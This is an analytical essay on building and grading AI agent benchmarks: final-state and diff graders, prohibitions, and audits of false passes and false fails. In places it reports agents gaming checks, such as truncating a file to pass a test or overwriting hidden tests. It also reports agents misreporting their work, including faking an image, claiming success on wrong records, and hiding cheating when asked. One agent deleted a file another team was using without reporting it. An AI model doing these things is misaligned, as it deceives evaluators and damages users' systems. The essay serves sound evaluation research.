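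A low score on FrontierCode could come from the terse request, the size of the change or the strict standard, and the overall score doesn't separate them. Cognition could narrow this down by also publishing results for the same changes on the behavioural tests alone.

It is also uncertain how closely the blockers match what maintainers do in practice. The maintainers wrote them in advance, and programs and models apply them, so nobody decides whether to merge a particular change. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because Cognition's reviewers found faults in it. This improves the reference, but it also suggests that agents may have to meet a higher standard in FrontierCode than human contributors had to meet in the projects.

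### Two benchmarks of paid work

Outside programming, the most striking contrast is between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Both compare an agent's deliverable with a professional's, and both are meant to represent paid work, but in February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares these two benchmarks and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work.

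| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Experts devised them | Professionals devised them and made them hard for models | Freelancers had completed them for clients |
| Typical work | Research and writing in 44 occupations | Financial models, legal and business analysis | 3D design, video, audio, architecture |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
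| Grader | Experts compare with a professional's work | A model applies a rubric | Experts compare with a professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The length of the projects may not explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, though Brand and Burnham give it as one reason. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks, but agents score much lower on it than on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also reports that, within the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

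The kind of work explains more. GDPval tasks mostly require documents and spreadsheets, which models can produce by writing text and code. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so many are animations, renders and 3D models. Models are weaker at these, which often require graphical software. The early harnesses made this worse because they ran on Linux, where Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't work, and at first allowed only an hour per project.

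The Center for AI Safety, which developed the Remote Labor Index with Scale Labs, later gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises each draft. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% with this harness, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for July. Because the harness improved along with the models, the rise can't be credited to the models alone.

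GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ less in their grading standards than in their scores. GDPval's 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties against the professional, and the Remote Labor Index also counts work that is at least as good as the professional's. Remote Labor Index evaluators must judge as a reasonable client would, which may be stricter than stating a preference, but that could hardly explain a 70-point gap.

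Realism doesn't explain it either. The Remote Labor Index has more authentic tasks, since clients paid for them, but both benchmarks give the agent one complete brief and never change it. They sample different parts of the economy, and a score for animation would badly mislead a firm that wants reports written, however realistic the animation projects were.

An automated judge can rank agents accurately but overstate how often they succeed, as happened when the Center for AI Safety built one to grade the Remote Labor Index. The center set the judge's threshold to match human verdicts on earlier models, which had an overall success rate of 3.3%. On newer models the judge greatly overstated success rates, reporting 17.9% for GPT-5.5, where human evaluators found 6.3%, and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, where they found 8.3%. Its ranking of the models still agreed closely with the human one (a rank correlation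 of 0.90, where 1 means the same order). A judge can go wrong on work such as one of GPT-5.5's deliverables, for which the model had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom. The fake was obvious only to someone who opened the crude 3D model that the picture was supposed to show.

### When an artificial task predicts well

A realistic task tests many things at once, and most of them may not help distinguish between agents. If one capability limits how well agents perform at work, an artificial test of that capability could predict their performance better than a realistic task whose score also depends on luck and irrelevant details.

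METR's 2025 experiment gives this view some support. On METR's own benchmark tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time when a task took people an hour. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* lists ways METR itself says those tasks differ from real ones, including automatic scoring and the absence of other agents to work with. Yet on real issues, which took people 1.3 hours on average, the model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, about the rate its benchmark results would have predicted. Those results did not predict that reviewers would find none of the patches ready to merge.

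Cognition's own figures support the same conclusion. The tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are fully specified. One is to write a version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that is at least 5,000 times as fast. Agents rarely get such precise requests at work. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 1.1 for three models that Cognition later ran on FrontierCode 2.0. SWE-2's score was 94% of GPT-6 Astra's on FrontierCode 1.1, 47% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 56% on FrontierCode 2.0. The third model, Kimi K3, follows the same pattern. The fully specified benchmark therefore predicted the gaps on FrontierCode 2.0 better than FrontierCode 1.1 did.

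This comparison covers only three models, and FrontierCode 2.0 is itself only a stand-in for work. Difficulty may also explain the result, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 are both hard enough to separate these models, whereas the models score close together on FrontierCode 1.1. Still, more realism did not bring better prediction in this case.

An artificial test can stop predicting performance at work when the main cause of agents' failures changes. Suppose that agents fail at the invoice job mainly because they misread scanned amounts. A synthetic test of reading numbers from scans would then rank them accurately. Once every agent reads scans reliably, they might differ instead in whether they notice that the firm is disputing an invoice, and the scanning test would no longer help the firm choose between them. Designers can detect this change only by watching agents do something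 close to the whole job.

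## Defining success without dictating the steps

An agent given the whole invoice job can do it in several ways. It might open the scanned invoices one by one, or export the list of unpaid bills from the accounting package and check it against the scans. It might update the ledger before or after it writes to the manager. The manager wouldn't care which route it took, so a grader that requires one of them is testing something other than whether the agent did the job.

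### Comparing calls with a reference

An older grading method passes an agent only if its tool calls match a reference sequence written in advance, call for call. This is reasonable for a single call that has one correct form, but with more steps, the number of correct sequences soon becomes unmanageable. For example, an agent can open six invoices in 6! = 720 different orders, and the reference contains only one of them. A more tolerant grader can ignore the order, but it would still fail an agent that replaced the six calls with one by exporting the list of unpaid invoices.

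Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, object that this kind of grading marks equivalent strategies as wrong and doesn't guarantee that the intended change took place. A grader that compares only the requests will accept a correctly worded request to update the ledger, even if the accounting package rejected it.

They argue this point without measuring it, but results from another benchmark suggest that successful runs would rarely match, call for call, a reference in which every call worked. Su, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierChallenge*, tested agents on long scientific computing tasks. In one harness, Claude Code, 94.2% of passing runs contained at least one tool error, compared with 80.7% of failing runs. The agents in those passing runs had recovered from their mistakes.

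### Grading the final state

Goal-state grading ignores the steps the agent takes. Let s_T be the state of the environment when the agent stops, and let G be the set of states in which the task counts as done. The run passes if s_T ∈ G and fails otherwise.

Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) express the same rule in *OS-Omni* as R(τ) = g(s_T), where g is the task's own grading program and s_T is the final state of the trajectory τ. The score therefore depends only on that final state. The benchmark covers computer use on six platforms. Its graders inspect what the software has saved, because a document can look finished on the screen when the exported file is wrong.

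If a task asks a question, the agent's answer counts as part of the final state.

Two benchmarks from 2024 helped establish the practice of grading tool-using agents by outcome. WorkBench gave agents 690 office tasks, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings, and checked what had changed in five databases. τ-bench had agents handle customer service for a shop or an airline, with a simulated customer and written company rules. It included a correct sequence of actions for each task but used that sequence only to work out how the database should look at the end, so an agent could take any route to that result. The grader also checked that the agent had told the customer certain facts.

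Both benchmarks rely on each task having a single correct end state. This makes grading simple, but the instruction must rule out every other reasonable result. It also lets an agent that does nothing pass whenever the correct outcome is an unchanged database, as happened in τ-bench.

Later papers disagree about whether τ-bench detects unwanted changes. Pysklo and colleagues write that it checks only the target state, while *CRM-Agent-Bench* describes it as also checking for extra effects. The second description seems right, because τ-bench compares the whole final database with the target state, so a stray edit anywhere would make them differ.

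Many tasks have more than one acceptable end state, though. The email to the manager can use any wording that gives the right information, and the ledger entry's timestamp depends on when the agent saves it. Designers therefore need a way to describe a large set of acceptable states without listing them.

### Comparing the environment before and after

One solution is to describe changes instead of states. The 224 tasks in *Agent-Diff* use copies of four office services: the messaging service Slack, the file store Box, the project tracker Linear and Google Calendar. In one Box task, the agent has to find two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis and delete the misfiled one. It must then read the other and give it the tag "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. The grader works as follows:

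1. It saves every table in the service's database before the agent starts.
2. When the agent stops, it saves the tables again and lists every record that the agent added, deleted or changed. Call this list Δ.
3. It sets aside changes to fields that the task's authors have marked as irrelevant, such as the time of the last update.
4. It looks for the required changes. Each requirement gives a kind of change, a type of record, conditions on the record's fields, and how many records should match. The Box task has two requirements: the agent deleted the misfiled copy, and the other copy has the new tag.
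5. If Δ still contains a change that no requirement explains, the task scores zero.

If R stands for the required changes and P for the permitted ones, a run passes when

R ⊆ Δ ⊆ R ∪ P

The left half of this condition tests whether the agent finished the work, and the right half tests whether it caused damage. An agent that meets eight of ten requirements but also deletes an unrelated file scores zero, even if the benchmark otherwise gives partial credit.

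The rule is strict because it forbids anything the authors did not think to permit. An agent that makes a temporary folder in Box and forgets to remove it would score zero, even though most employers would not mind. The rule also depends on what the copied services record. For example, Pysklo and colleagues leave out notifications because the agent can't see them, but in a real firm a careless change to a shared calendar might notify forty people.

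*CRM-Agent-Bench* takes the opposite default and lets the agent change anything that a task's contract doesn't mention. Each of its 555 tasks has its own contract, which lists the checks for that task. In 107 tasks, the contract lists actions that the agent must never attempt, and in 45 it lists records that must stay unchanged. *CRM-Agent-Bench* can therefore pass an agent that makes a harmful change the contract omits, while *Agent-Diff* can fail one for a harmless change that its specification omits. *Agent-Diff*'s stricter default seems better for work on a firm's accounts, where a stray edit may go unnoticed for months.

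One run from *CRM-Agent-Bench* shows why a grader should look at the records. An agent processed a customer's $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was correct and it took the required actions in the required order, so those checks passed. Only the check on the final state failed, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

But *CRM-Agent-Bench* only partly grades by goal state. Contracts for 529 of its tasks require particular actions, 164 require a particular order, and only 200 check the state of the records. A missing or wrong action was the most common recorded reason for failure in all 16 systems tested, at 54 to 157 tasks per system. When a run fails several checks, the benchmark records the action check first. These counts don't separate agents that left the work undone from agents that did it another way. The problem may be small, since each business area has only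 8 to 25 tools and a given change can often be made in just one way. It would grow if the agents could write their own code, as they do in *Agent-Diff*.

A pass-or-fail grade also doesn't show whether a failed run did any harm. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases in 28 tasks on Windows software, most of them set in offices and clinics. It records whether the agent reported success and whether it left the system in an acceptable state. In a "valid failure", the agent gives up and leaves the records as they were. In an "invalid success", it reports that it has finished but left something wrong. One agent added a new dental patient, reported success and returned a plausible record, but the database held the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

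The tested models are no longer the latest, but their results show how differently agents can fail. With instructions written by experts, GPT-5.4 completed 3.6% of the tasks and did no damage in the rest. Kimi K2.5 completed 42.9% and left the system in a bad state in 35.7%. These percentages are rough because each task was run only once. Still, a firm might reasonably prefer an agent that fails harmlessly to one that completes somewhat more tasks but leaves the system in a bad state in a third of them.

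### The goal state for the invoices

The designer can set out the whole goal state for the invoice task in a small table.

| | Ledger | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Must appear | One new entry for overdue supplier invoices, with the correct total and the date of the report | One message to the manager that gives the same total, lists the invoices counted and mentions any doubtful ones |
| May appear | Any wording in the note field, any time of saving | Any wording, layout or way of writing the number, and a leftover draft |
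| Must not appear | A second entry, an edit to an earlier entry, or a payment | A message to anybody else, including the suppliers |

The instruction has to define which invoices count as overdue, because the "correct total" depends on that definition. The table does not specify which files the agent opens, how it adds up the amounts or whether it writes the email first.

Programs can check nearly all of this. They can find the new ledger entry, compare the amount, count the sent messages and confirm that nothing else changed. Judging whether the email makes the doubtful invoices clear to a busy manager is harder and probably needs a person or a model.

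Each required change includes the word "one" for the same reason that the checkout example includes the loyalty balance. An agent that receives an error message after saving the entry might well save it again, and a grader that only checked for a correct entry would pass the run despite the duplicate.

### A contract for deliverables

Scientific or engineering work usually produces a set of files, which the database comparison doesn't fit well. *FrontierChallenge* uses a contract that lists what the agent must deliver. In one biology task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of a wound closing in a layer of cells, covering two groups, three time points and three repeats. The experimenter has outlined the open area in white. The agent has to deliver an analysis script, a table of measurements for each image, a table of statistics for the groups, two labelled plots and a report on the methods.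 It must measure the marked area in every image and compare the groups at 12 and 24 hours, but it can choose how to measure the area.

Each task has a grader that checks the files, numbers, formats and figures, runs the code, and tests whether the deliverables agree with one another. When a requirement calls for judgment, a model grades it three times and the grader averages the results. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a task counts as passed only at 99.9 or above, which allows for small variations in the averages.

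Su and colleagues ran twelve models on 97 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code did best, each passing 20 tasks (20.6%). Average scores were much higher, at up to 87.9.

Some of that difference is arithmetic. An agent that met each of a task's 20 requirements 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them in only about 36% of its attempts (0.95²⁰). A strict contract therefore turns small, frequent omissions into a low pass rate, which is fair if the client needs every item. A biologist who receives everything except the script can't repeat the analysis, but one who receives a plot with an unlabelled axis can fix it in a minute.

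The results for electrochemistry and environmental science are harder to interpret. The best average score there was 94.9, yet no agent passed any of the six tasks. All the agents may have neglected the same requirement, or the model that judged their work may rarely have given full marks. The second explanation has some support, because 85% of the failed submissions in this field fell short on points that the model judged, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry. Experts could settle the question by regrading a few of the submissions that nearly passed.

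The agents' own reports were little help in telling finished from unfinished work. Of the 849 failed runs in Claude Code, 75.5% ended with a message in which the agent claimed to have finished, compared with 90.1% of the runs that passed.

### Taking away the instructions

A benchmark can grade the final state and still dictate the steps if its instructions specify what the agent should do at each stage. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference such guidance makes. It gave 19 language models 56 tasks in neuroimaging, the analysis of brain scans. Of these tasks, 16 use a single tool, 23 chain several processing steps, 5 analyse groups of people and 12 contain faulty data.

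Each task has two versions, both of which state the scientific goal and the required outputs. One adds a protocol that names the tools, processing steps and settings. The other replaces the protocol with an instruction to use the software's standard defaults for anything the goal doesn't specify. The scans, reference answers, tolerances and graders are identical, so a difference in scores reflects the missing protocol or chance variation between runs.

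Zhong and colleagues still specified a method in the goal if the choice could change the scientific answer. Examples are the definition of a mask, which marks the part of the brain that the analysis covers, and the threshold above which a scan counts as positive. Without these, two competent analysts could deliver different numbers and both be right. The same rule would be useful in other benchmarks. The invoice instruction, for example, should specify which date decides whether a bill is overdue, but it needn't specify which program to open.

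The graders compared images, tables and numbers with the references. A mask, for instance, had to score at least 0.95 on a standard measure of overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. The scoring did not use a model. For most tasks, correctness was the share of people in the dataset whose results passed every check.

| | With protocol | Without protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, the best model | 0.994 | 0.949 |
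| Range of the 11 closed-weight models | 0.935 to 0.994 | 0.810 to 0.949 |
| Range of the 8 open-weight models | 0.497 to 0.845 | 0.125 to 0.658 |
| Tasks that all of 15 models solved fully | 29 of 56 | 2 of 56 |

All 19 models did worse without the protocol. Mean correctness fell by 0.09 for the closed-weight models and by 0.38 for the open-weight models. The last row covers the closed-weight models and the four best open-weight ones.

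The fall was concentrated in the longer tasks. The three best open-weight models lost 0.61 on tasks with several processing steps but only 0.14 on single-tool tasks. With the protocol, the three best closed-weight models solved every task with sound data. A benchmark that supplied the steps would therefore have shown that the leading models can follow a procedure, but would hardly have distinguished between them.

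Some of the fall could come from the grading. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that fixed reference outputs can penalise a scientifically defensible alternative. An agent without a protocol has more chances to choose one. This probably explains little of the loss among the open-weight models, because Claude Opus 5.5 lost only 0.045 under the same graders, which shows that an agent can reach nearly all the reference answers from the goal and the defaults.

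The contrast between the two groups of models may reflect size more than whether the weights are public. The researchers ran the open-weight models on their own machines, and the largest has 122 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. Each model had only one run in each condition, so small differences between individual models could be due to chance.

In the second condition, the harness still let the agents choose what to read from a library of 13 written guides to the software and types of scan. This resembles a real laboratory, where a new analyst would have manuals but no step-by-step instructions for the particular study.

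In the tasks with faulty data, some scans are corrupt or lack information that the analysis needs. The agent has to report the problem and must not invent a result. The designer can allow for this in the goal state by including "explained why it couldn't be done" among the acceptable endings. In the invoice task, if a scan is unreadable, the agent should say so in the email rather than enter a guess in the ledger.

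### Forbidden shortcuts

A grader that checks only the final state will pass an agent that reached it by improper means. The agent might take the total from a colleague's private draft, or open the ledger with the manager's password. Some misconduct leaves no trace in the final state, such as reading a confidential file, attempting something that the software blocks, or making a forbidden change and then undoing it.

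Agents do take such shortcuts, and some take them often. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The test reports how often each of 20 models cheated, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

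These rates depend on how tempting the 25 scenarios are, so they aren't estimates of how often agents cheat at work. The spread between models is more informative, since all of them faced the same temptations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had earlier given five frontier models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

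In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, the agent has to free up space in file storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A before-and-after comparison would show that the file was gone, but the grader would also have to check whether it had been in use. Because the task calls for deletions, a rule against unexpected ones isn't enough to determine whether this one was wrong.

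Returning to reference sequences would stop most of these shortcuts, but it would also reject legitimate alternatives, because a reference sequence accepts only one route. It is better to keep the goal state and add prohibitions, such as "do not pay any invoice" or "do not email suppliers". If F is the set of trajectories that contain forbidden conduct, a run passes when s_T ∈ G and τ ∉ F. The agent can still choose any route outside F.

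Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, put such rules into everyday office tasks, for example by forbidding the agent to contact certain people or reveal passwords. They keep three records of each run: the agent's tool calls, the logs of the services it used, and a snapshot of the environment afterwards. The score is

safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

where robustness is the share of tools that the agent got working again after they had failed. Because safety multiplies the rest, an agent can't make up for a violation by doing the task well.

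They also tested whether a language model could do the checking alone. The model received the full transcript, including every tool call, and the code of the benchmark's graders. It lacked only the service logs and the snapshot. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) that the full system had found. Reviewers who didn't know which system had flagged these 12 cases agreed that all were violations.

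The model had access to the trajectory, although Ye and colleagues present this as a failure of grading without such access. The result better supports a narrower claim, that when a rule is definite, such as never emailing a certain address, a program that searches the records for that address is more reliable than a model that reads the transcript and judges it. The count of 27 is small and excludes violations that both systems missed.

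Benchmarks need to report compliance with prohibitions together with task completion, because an agent that does very little will break few rules. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 165 tasks include at least one prohibition. Agents respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs on these tasks but met the whole contract in only 66.8%. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record on prohibitions but came 14th of 16 models overall.

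A list of prohibitions also covers only what its writers foresaw. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, but in *CRM-Agent-Bench* it had the highest score and respected the prohibitions in 92.1% of the tasks that had any. The two tests differ in many ways, so these results don't conflict, but they suggest that obeying stated rules is weak evidence that an agent will avoid shortcuts nobody listed. Evaluators can find such shortcuts by reading a sample of the runs that passed, and then add a rule for each.

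Outcome grades roughly reflect how well an agent works. *FrontierChallenge* used a separate panel of models, which did not see the reference answers, to rate how the agents went about their tasks, including whether they relied on evidence and corrected their own mistakes. Across 12 combinations of model and harness, the panel's ratings correlated at 0.83 with the pass rate. Within single tasks, the average correlation between ratings and scores was 0.48. A good score is therefore fair evidence of careful work over a whole benchmark, but much weaker evidence about a single run.

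### When the method is part of the job

Sometimes the person who receives the work would reject a correct result because of how the agent obtained it. A bank must confirm a customer's identity before it discloses a balance, so an agent that skips the check is at fault even if it gives the right balance to the right person. Similarly, a firm may require a second person to approve every ledger entry over a certain amount.

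In such cases the success criterion should include the required step, and the instruction should state it unless any competent worker would know it. The grader can then check that step without prescribing the others. If approval has to come before the ledger entry, the grader needs to confirm only that the approval came first, and the agent can read the invoices in any way.

When a task requires a particular step, designers can often have the agent leave evidence of it in the final state, such as a dated approval record or the analysis script that *FrontierChallenge* asks for. The firm may also need this evidence later to show an auditor how it arrived at the figure.

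Other preferences about method are better measured separately from correctness. *NIBench* gives each agent a separate compliance score for how far it kept to preferred tools and avoided forbidden commands, so an agent can get full marks for correctness and a low score for compliance. The compliance score is useful to a laboratory that wants all its analyses done with the same software, but a laboratory that only needs the right answer can ignore it.

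## When the instruction and the grader disagree

Designers state the goal of a task twice, in an instruction for the agent and in code or a rubric for the grader. The agent sees only the instruction. If the two differ, an agent can follow the instruction and still fail, or pass without following it.

### Acceptable results and accepted results

A task is minimally ambiguous when competent readers of the instruction agree on which results count as finished work and the grader accepts exactly those results. A false fail occurs when the grader rejects a result that a competent reader would accept, and a false pass occurs when it accepts one that a competent reader would not.

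Suppose the invoice instruction asks for an email with the overdue total, and the grader searches the email for the text "4,310.00". An agent that writes "£4,310" gives the manager the right amount but fails, while an agent that lists six possible totals passes if one of them is "4,310.00". The check is both too strict and too lenient, so the designer can't fix it just by loosening or tightening it. The grader has to accept the amount in any ordinary format and confirm that the email gives only one total.

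Sometimes there is no single set A. If the instruction doesn't say whether an invoice due today is overdue, two good bookkeepers may deliver different totals, and a grader that knows only one of them will fail the other bookkeeper however well somebody has programmed it. The designer can settle the question in the instruction or accept both totals. (A designer may also leave a request vague on purpose, to see whether the agent asks.)

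### What grading errors do to a score

Let p be the share of runs in which an agent truly succeeds, f the share of correct results that the grader rejects, and g the share of incorrect results that it accepts. Then

observed pass rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

With f = 0.15 and g = 0.05, an agent with a true success rate of 0.9 has an observed rate of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.77, and one with a true rate of 0.8 has an observed rate of 0.69. A perfect agent scores 0.85, and an agent that never succeeds scores 0.05.

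The formula equals g + p(1 − f − g), so the errors shrink every true difference between agents by the same factor, 1 − f − g. Here that factor is 0.8, so a lead of 10 points becomes 8. Running the tasks more often doesn't help, because the same errors recur in every run.

The ranking of agents is reliable only if f and g are the same for all of them. Suppose the weaker agent writes in the style of the reference solution, so the grader rejects only 2% of its correct results. Its observed rate rises from 0.69 to 0.79, and it ranks above the better agent.

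The formula covers only grader errors. If a task is impossible because a website has disappeared, p itself falls, and a better grader won't raise it.

### Tests that demand more than the instruction

SWE-bench is prone to marking correct solutions as failures because different people wrote each task's instruction and its tests. The instruction is a user's description of the problem, and the tests come from the programmer who solved it.

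OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of tasks that had already passed one expert review. In 2024, the company had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The new audit covered the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

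In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforce implementation details that the description doesn't mention. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests check its behavior. In a further 18.8%, the tests check functionality that the description leaves out. For example, one task is based on a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate problems. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other flaws.

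OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, where false fails are most likely, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. An agent that solved everything except those 82 tasks would score 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so little room remained for measuring progress. Models had also memorised some of the solutions, which inflated their scores.

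OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation after an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and agents' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks:

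- Investigating agents examined each task several times, with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before reading the pipeline's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. There were four kinds of flaws, and not all of them make a task harder.

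| Flaw | What is wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They enforce details that the instruction doesn't specify | False fail |
| Underspecified instruction | It omits requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests | They check only part of the requested feature | False pass |
| Misleading instruction | It points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False fail |

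A model can score 80.3% even if about 30% of the tasks are broken, because not every broken task rejects all correct work. Low-coverage tests, for example, make a task easier to pass. Low coverage was the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks by the engineers' count and 4.1% by the pipeline's. By the engineers' count, another 24.7% of tasks have a flaw of another kind. An agent that passed every task outside that 24.7% would score 75.3%, so a model at 80.3% must also have passed at least a fifth of the tasks within it.

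An agent can sometimes pass a broken task. If the tests require a function name that the instructions don't mention, the agent may choose that name because the rest of the project follows the same pattern, or may remember it from training. A high score therefore isn't evidence that the flaws are harmless. The tests probably accept some incomplete fixes and reject some correct ones.

### Passing runs that missed a requirement

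Audits that start from failed tasks find few false passes. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started instead from 4,487 runs that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each run, a model split the instruction into requirements, looked for any that the agent's code might violate, and wrote a test for each suspected violation. The researchers kept a test only if the reference solution passed it. A second model then discarded tests for anything the instruction didn't ask for. If the agent's code failed one of the remaining tests, the run counted as a false pass.

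By this method, 34.4% of the passing runs violated a requirement. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, which uses its own tests to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. Removing the false passes lowered the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

In some of these runs, the agent had plainly cheated. In one DeepSWE task, the official test checked that one compressed file was smaller than another, but never tried to open the smaller file. The agent cut off the end of the file until it was small enough, which made it impossible to decompress.

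Other cases depend on how strictly one reads the instruction. To save money, Yao and colleagues tried writing tests for a few runs of each task and reusing them on the rest. This method rejected 1,863 runs on three of the benchmarks, but the full audit had cleared about half of them. They attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified instructions. The corrected pass rate is also one-sided, because they re-examined only passes. They assume that official tests never require more than the instruction does. OpenAI found this to be false for many SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so some of the failures should count as successes.

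An agent that does nothing passes a τ-bench task whenever the database should stay unchanged. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty replies passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, more than the 35% of a real agent running on GPT-4o. It scores 6% on the retail tasks.

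These are false passes, because a manager would not accept silence as a refusal. The error rate g depends heavily on what the agent does, since the grader wrongly passes a do-nothing agent on all of these tasks and an agent that wrongly changes the ticket on none. The flaw persisted after its discovery in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined 146 τ²-bench tasks and found 23 airline tasks in which an agent that did nothing still received full marks.

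Zhu and colleagues found other large errors in well-known benchmarks. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the archive without the password and score 100% by replacing the tests with one that always passed. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the values in its test data but not the data's shape or memory layout, and it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

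OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer. The graders for 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks stopped working because real websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which lowered a leading open agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points. A grader that matches its instruction when a benchmark comes out can therefore stop matching it a year later.

### Wrong failures in computer-use benchmarks

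*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 failed runs from five benchmarks. Two models from different companies read each complete run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed, plus 30 on which they agreed. According to the final labels, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The grader had rejected a correct result in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was broken in 4.7%.

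| Benchmark | Failed runs | Correct result rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office records) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

The errors reflect how each benchmark grades. WebArena matches text, and it marked an agent wrong for a correct list of the five posts it was asked to find. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one ran into a broken search engine and then a CAPTCHA. WorkArena checks database fields and had no wrong verdicts, but 24 runs are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

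The 15.3% can't be used as f in the formula because it includes broken tasks and is a share of failures, while f is a share of correct results. Converting one to the other requires knowing how often the agents pass. For example, the grader rejected a correct result in 10.7% of failures. If there are no false passes and agents pass 20% of runs, then in 100 runs the grader wrongly rejects about 9 correct results and accepts 20, so f is about 30%. If agents pass 80%, it wrongly rejects about 2 and accepts 80, so f is under 3%. Yao and colleagues' 34.4% is a share of passes, so it can't be used as g either.

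The labels are uncertain. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts labeled wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the four sets of labels. These were mostly the hard cases, so there would be less disagreement over the full sample. The audit also can't detect false passes, because it sampled only failures.

### Checks before release

A reference solution tests the grader on only one member of A. The reference solutions for the type-hints and SymPy tasks passed, although the graders rejected other correct work.

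A reference solution may also rely on knowledge that the agent doesn't have. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) gives the example of a task with misspelt invoices. The task's author knows which misspellings are in the data and writes a solution that catches exactly those, although other reasonable ways of cleaning the data would miss some. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, wants reference solutions to include the investigation an agent would have to do before solving the problem.

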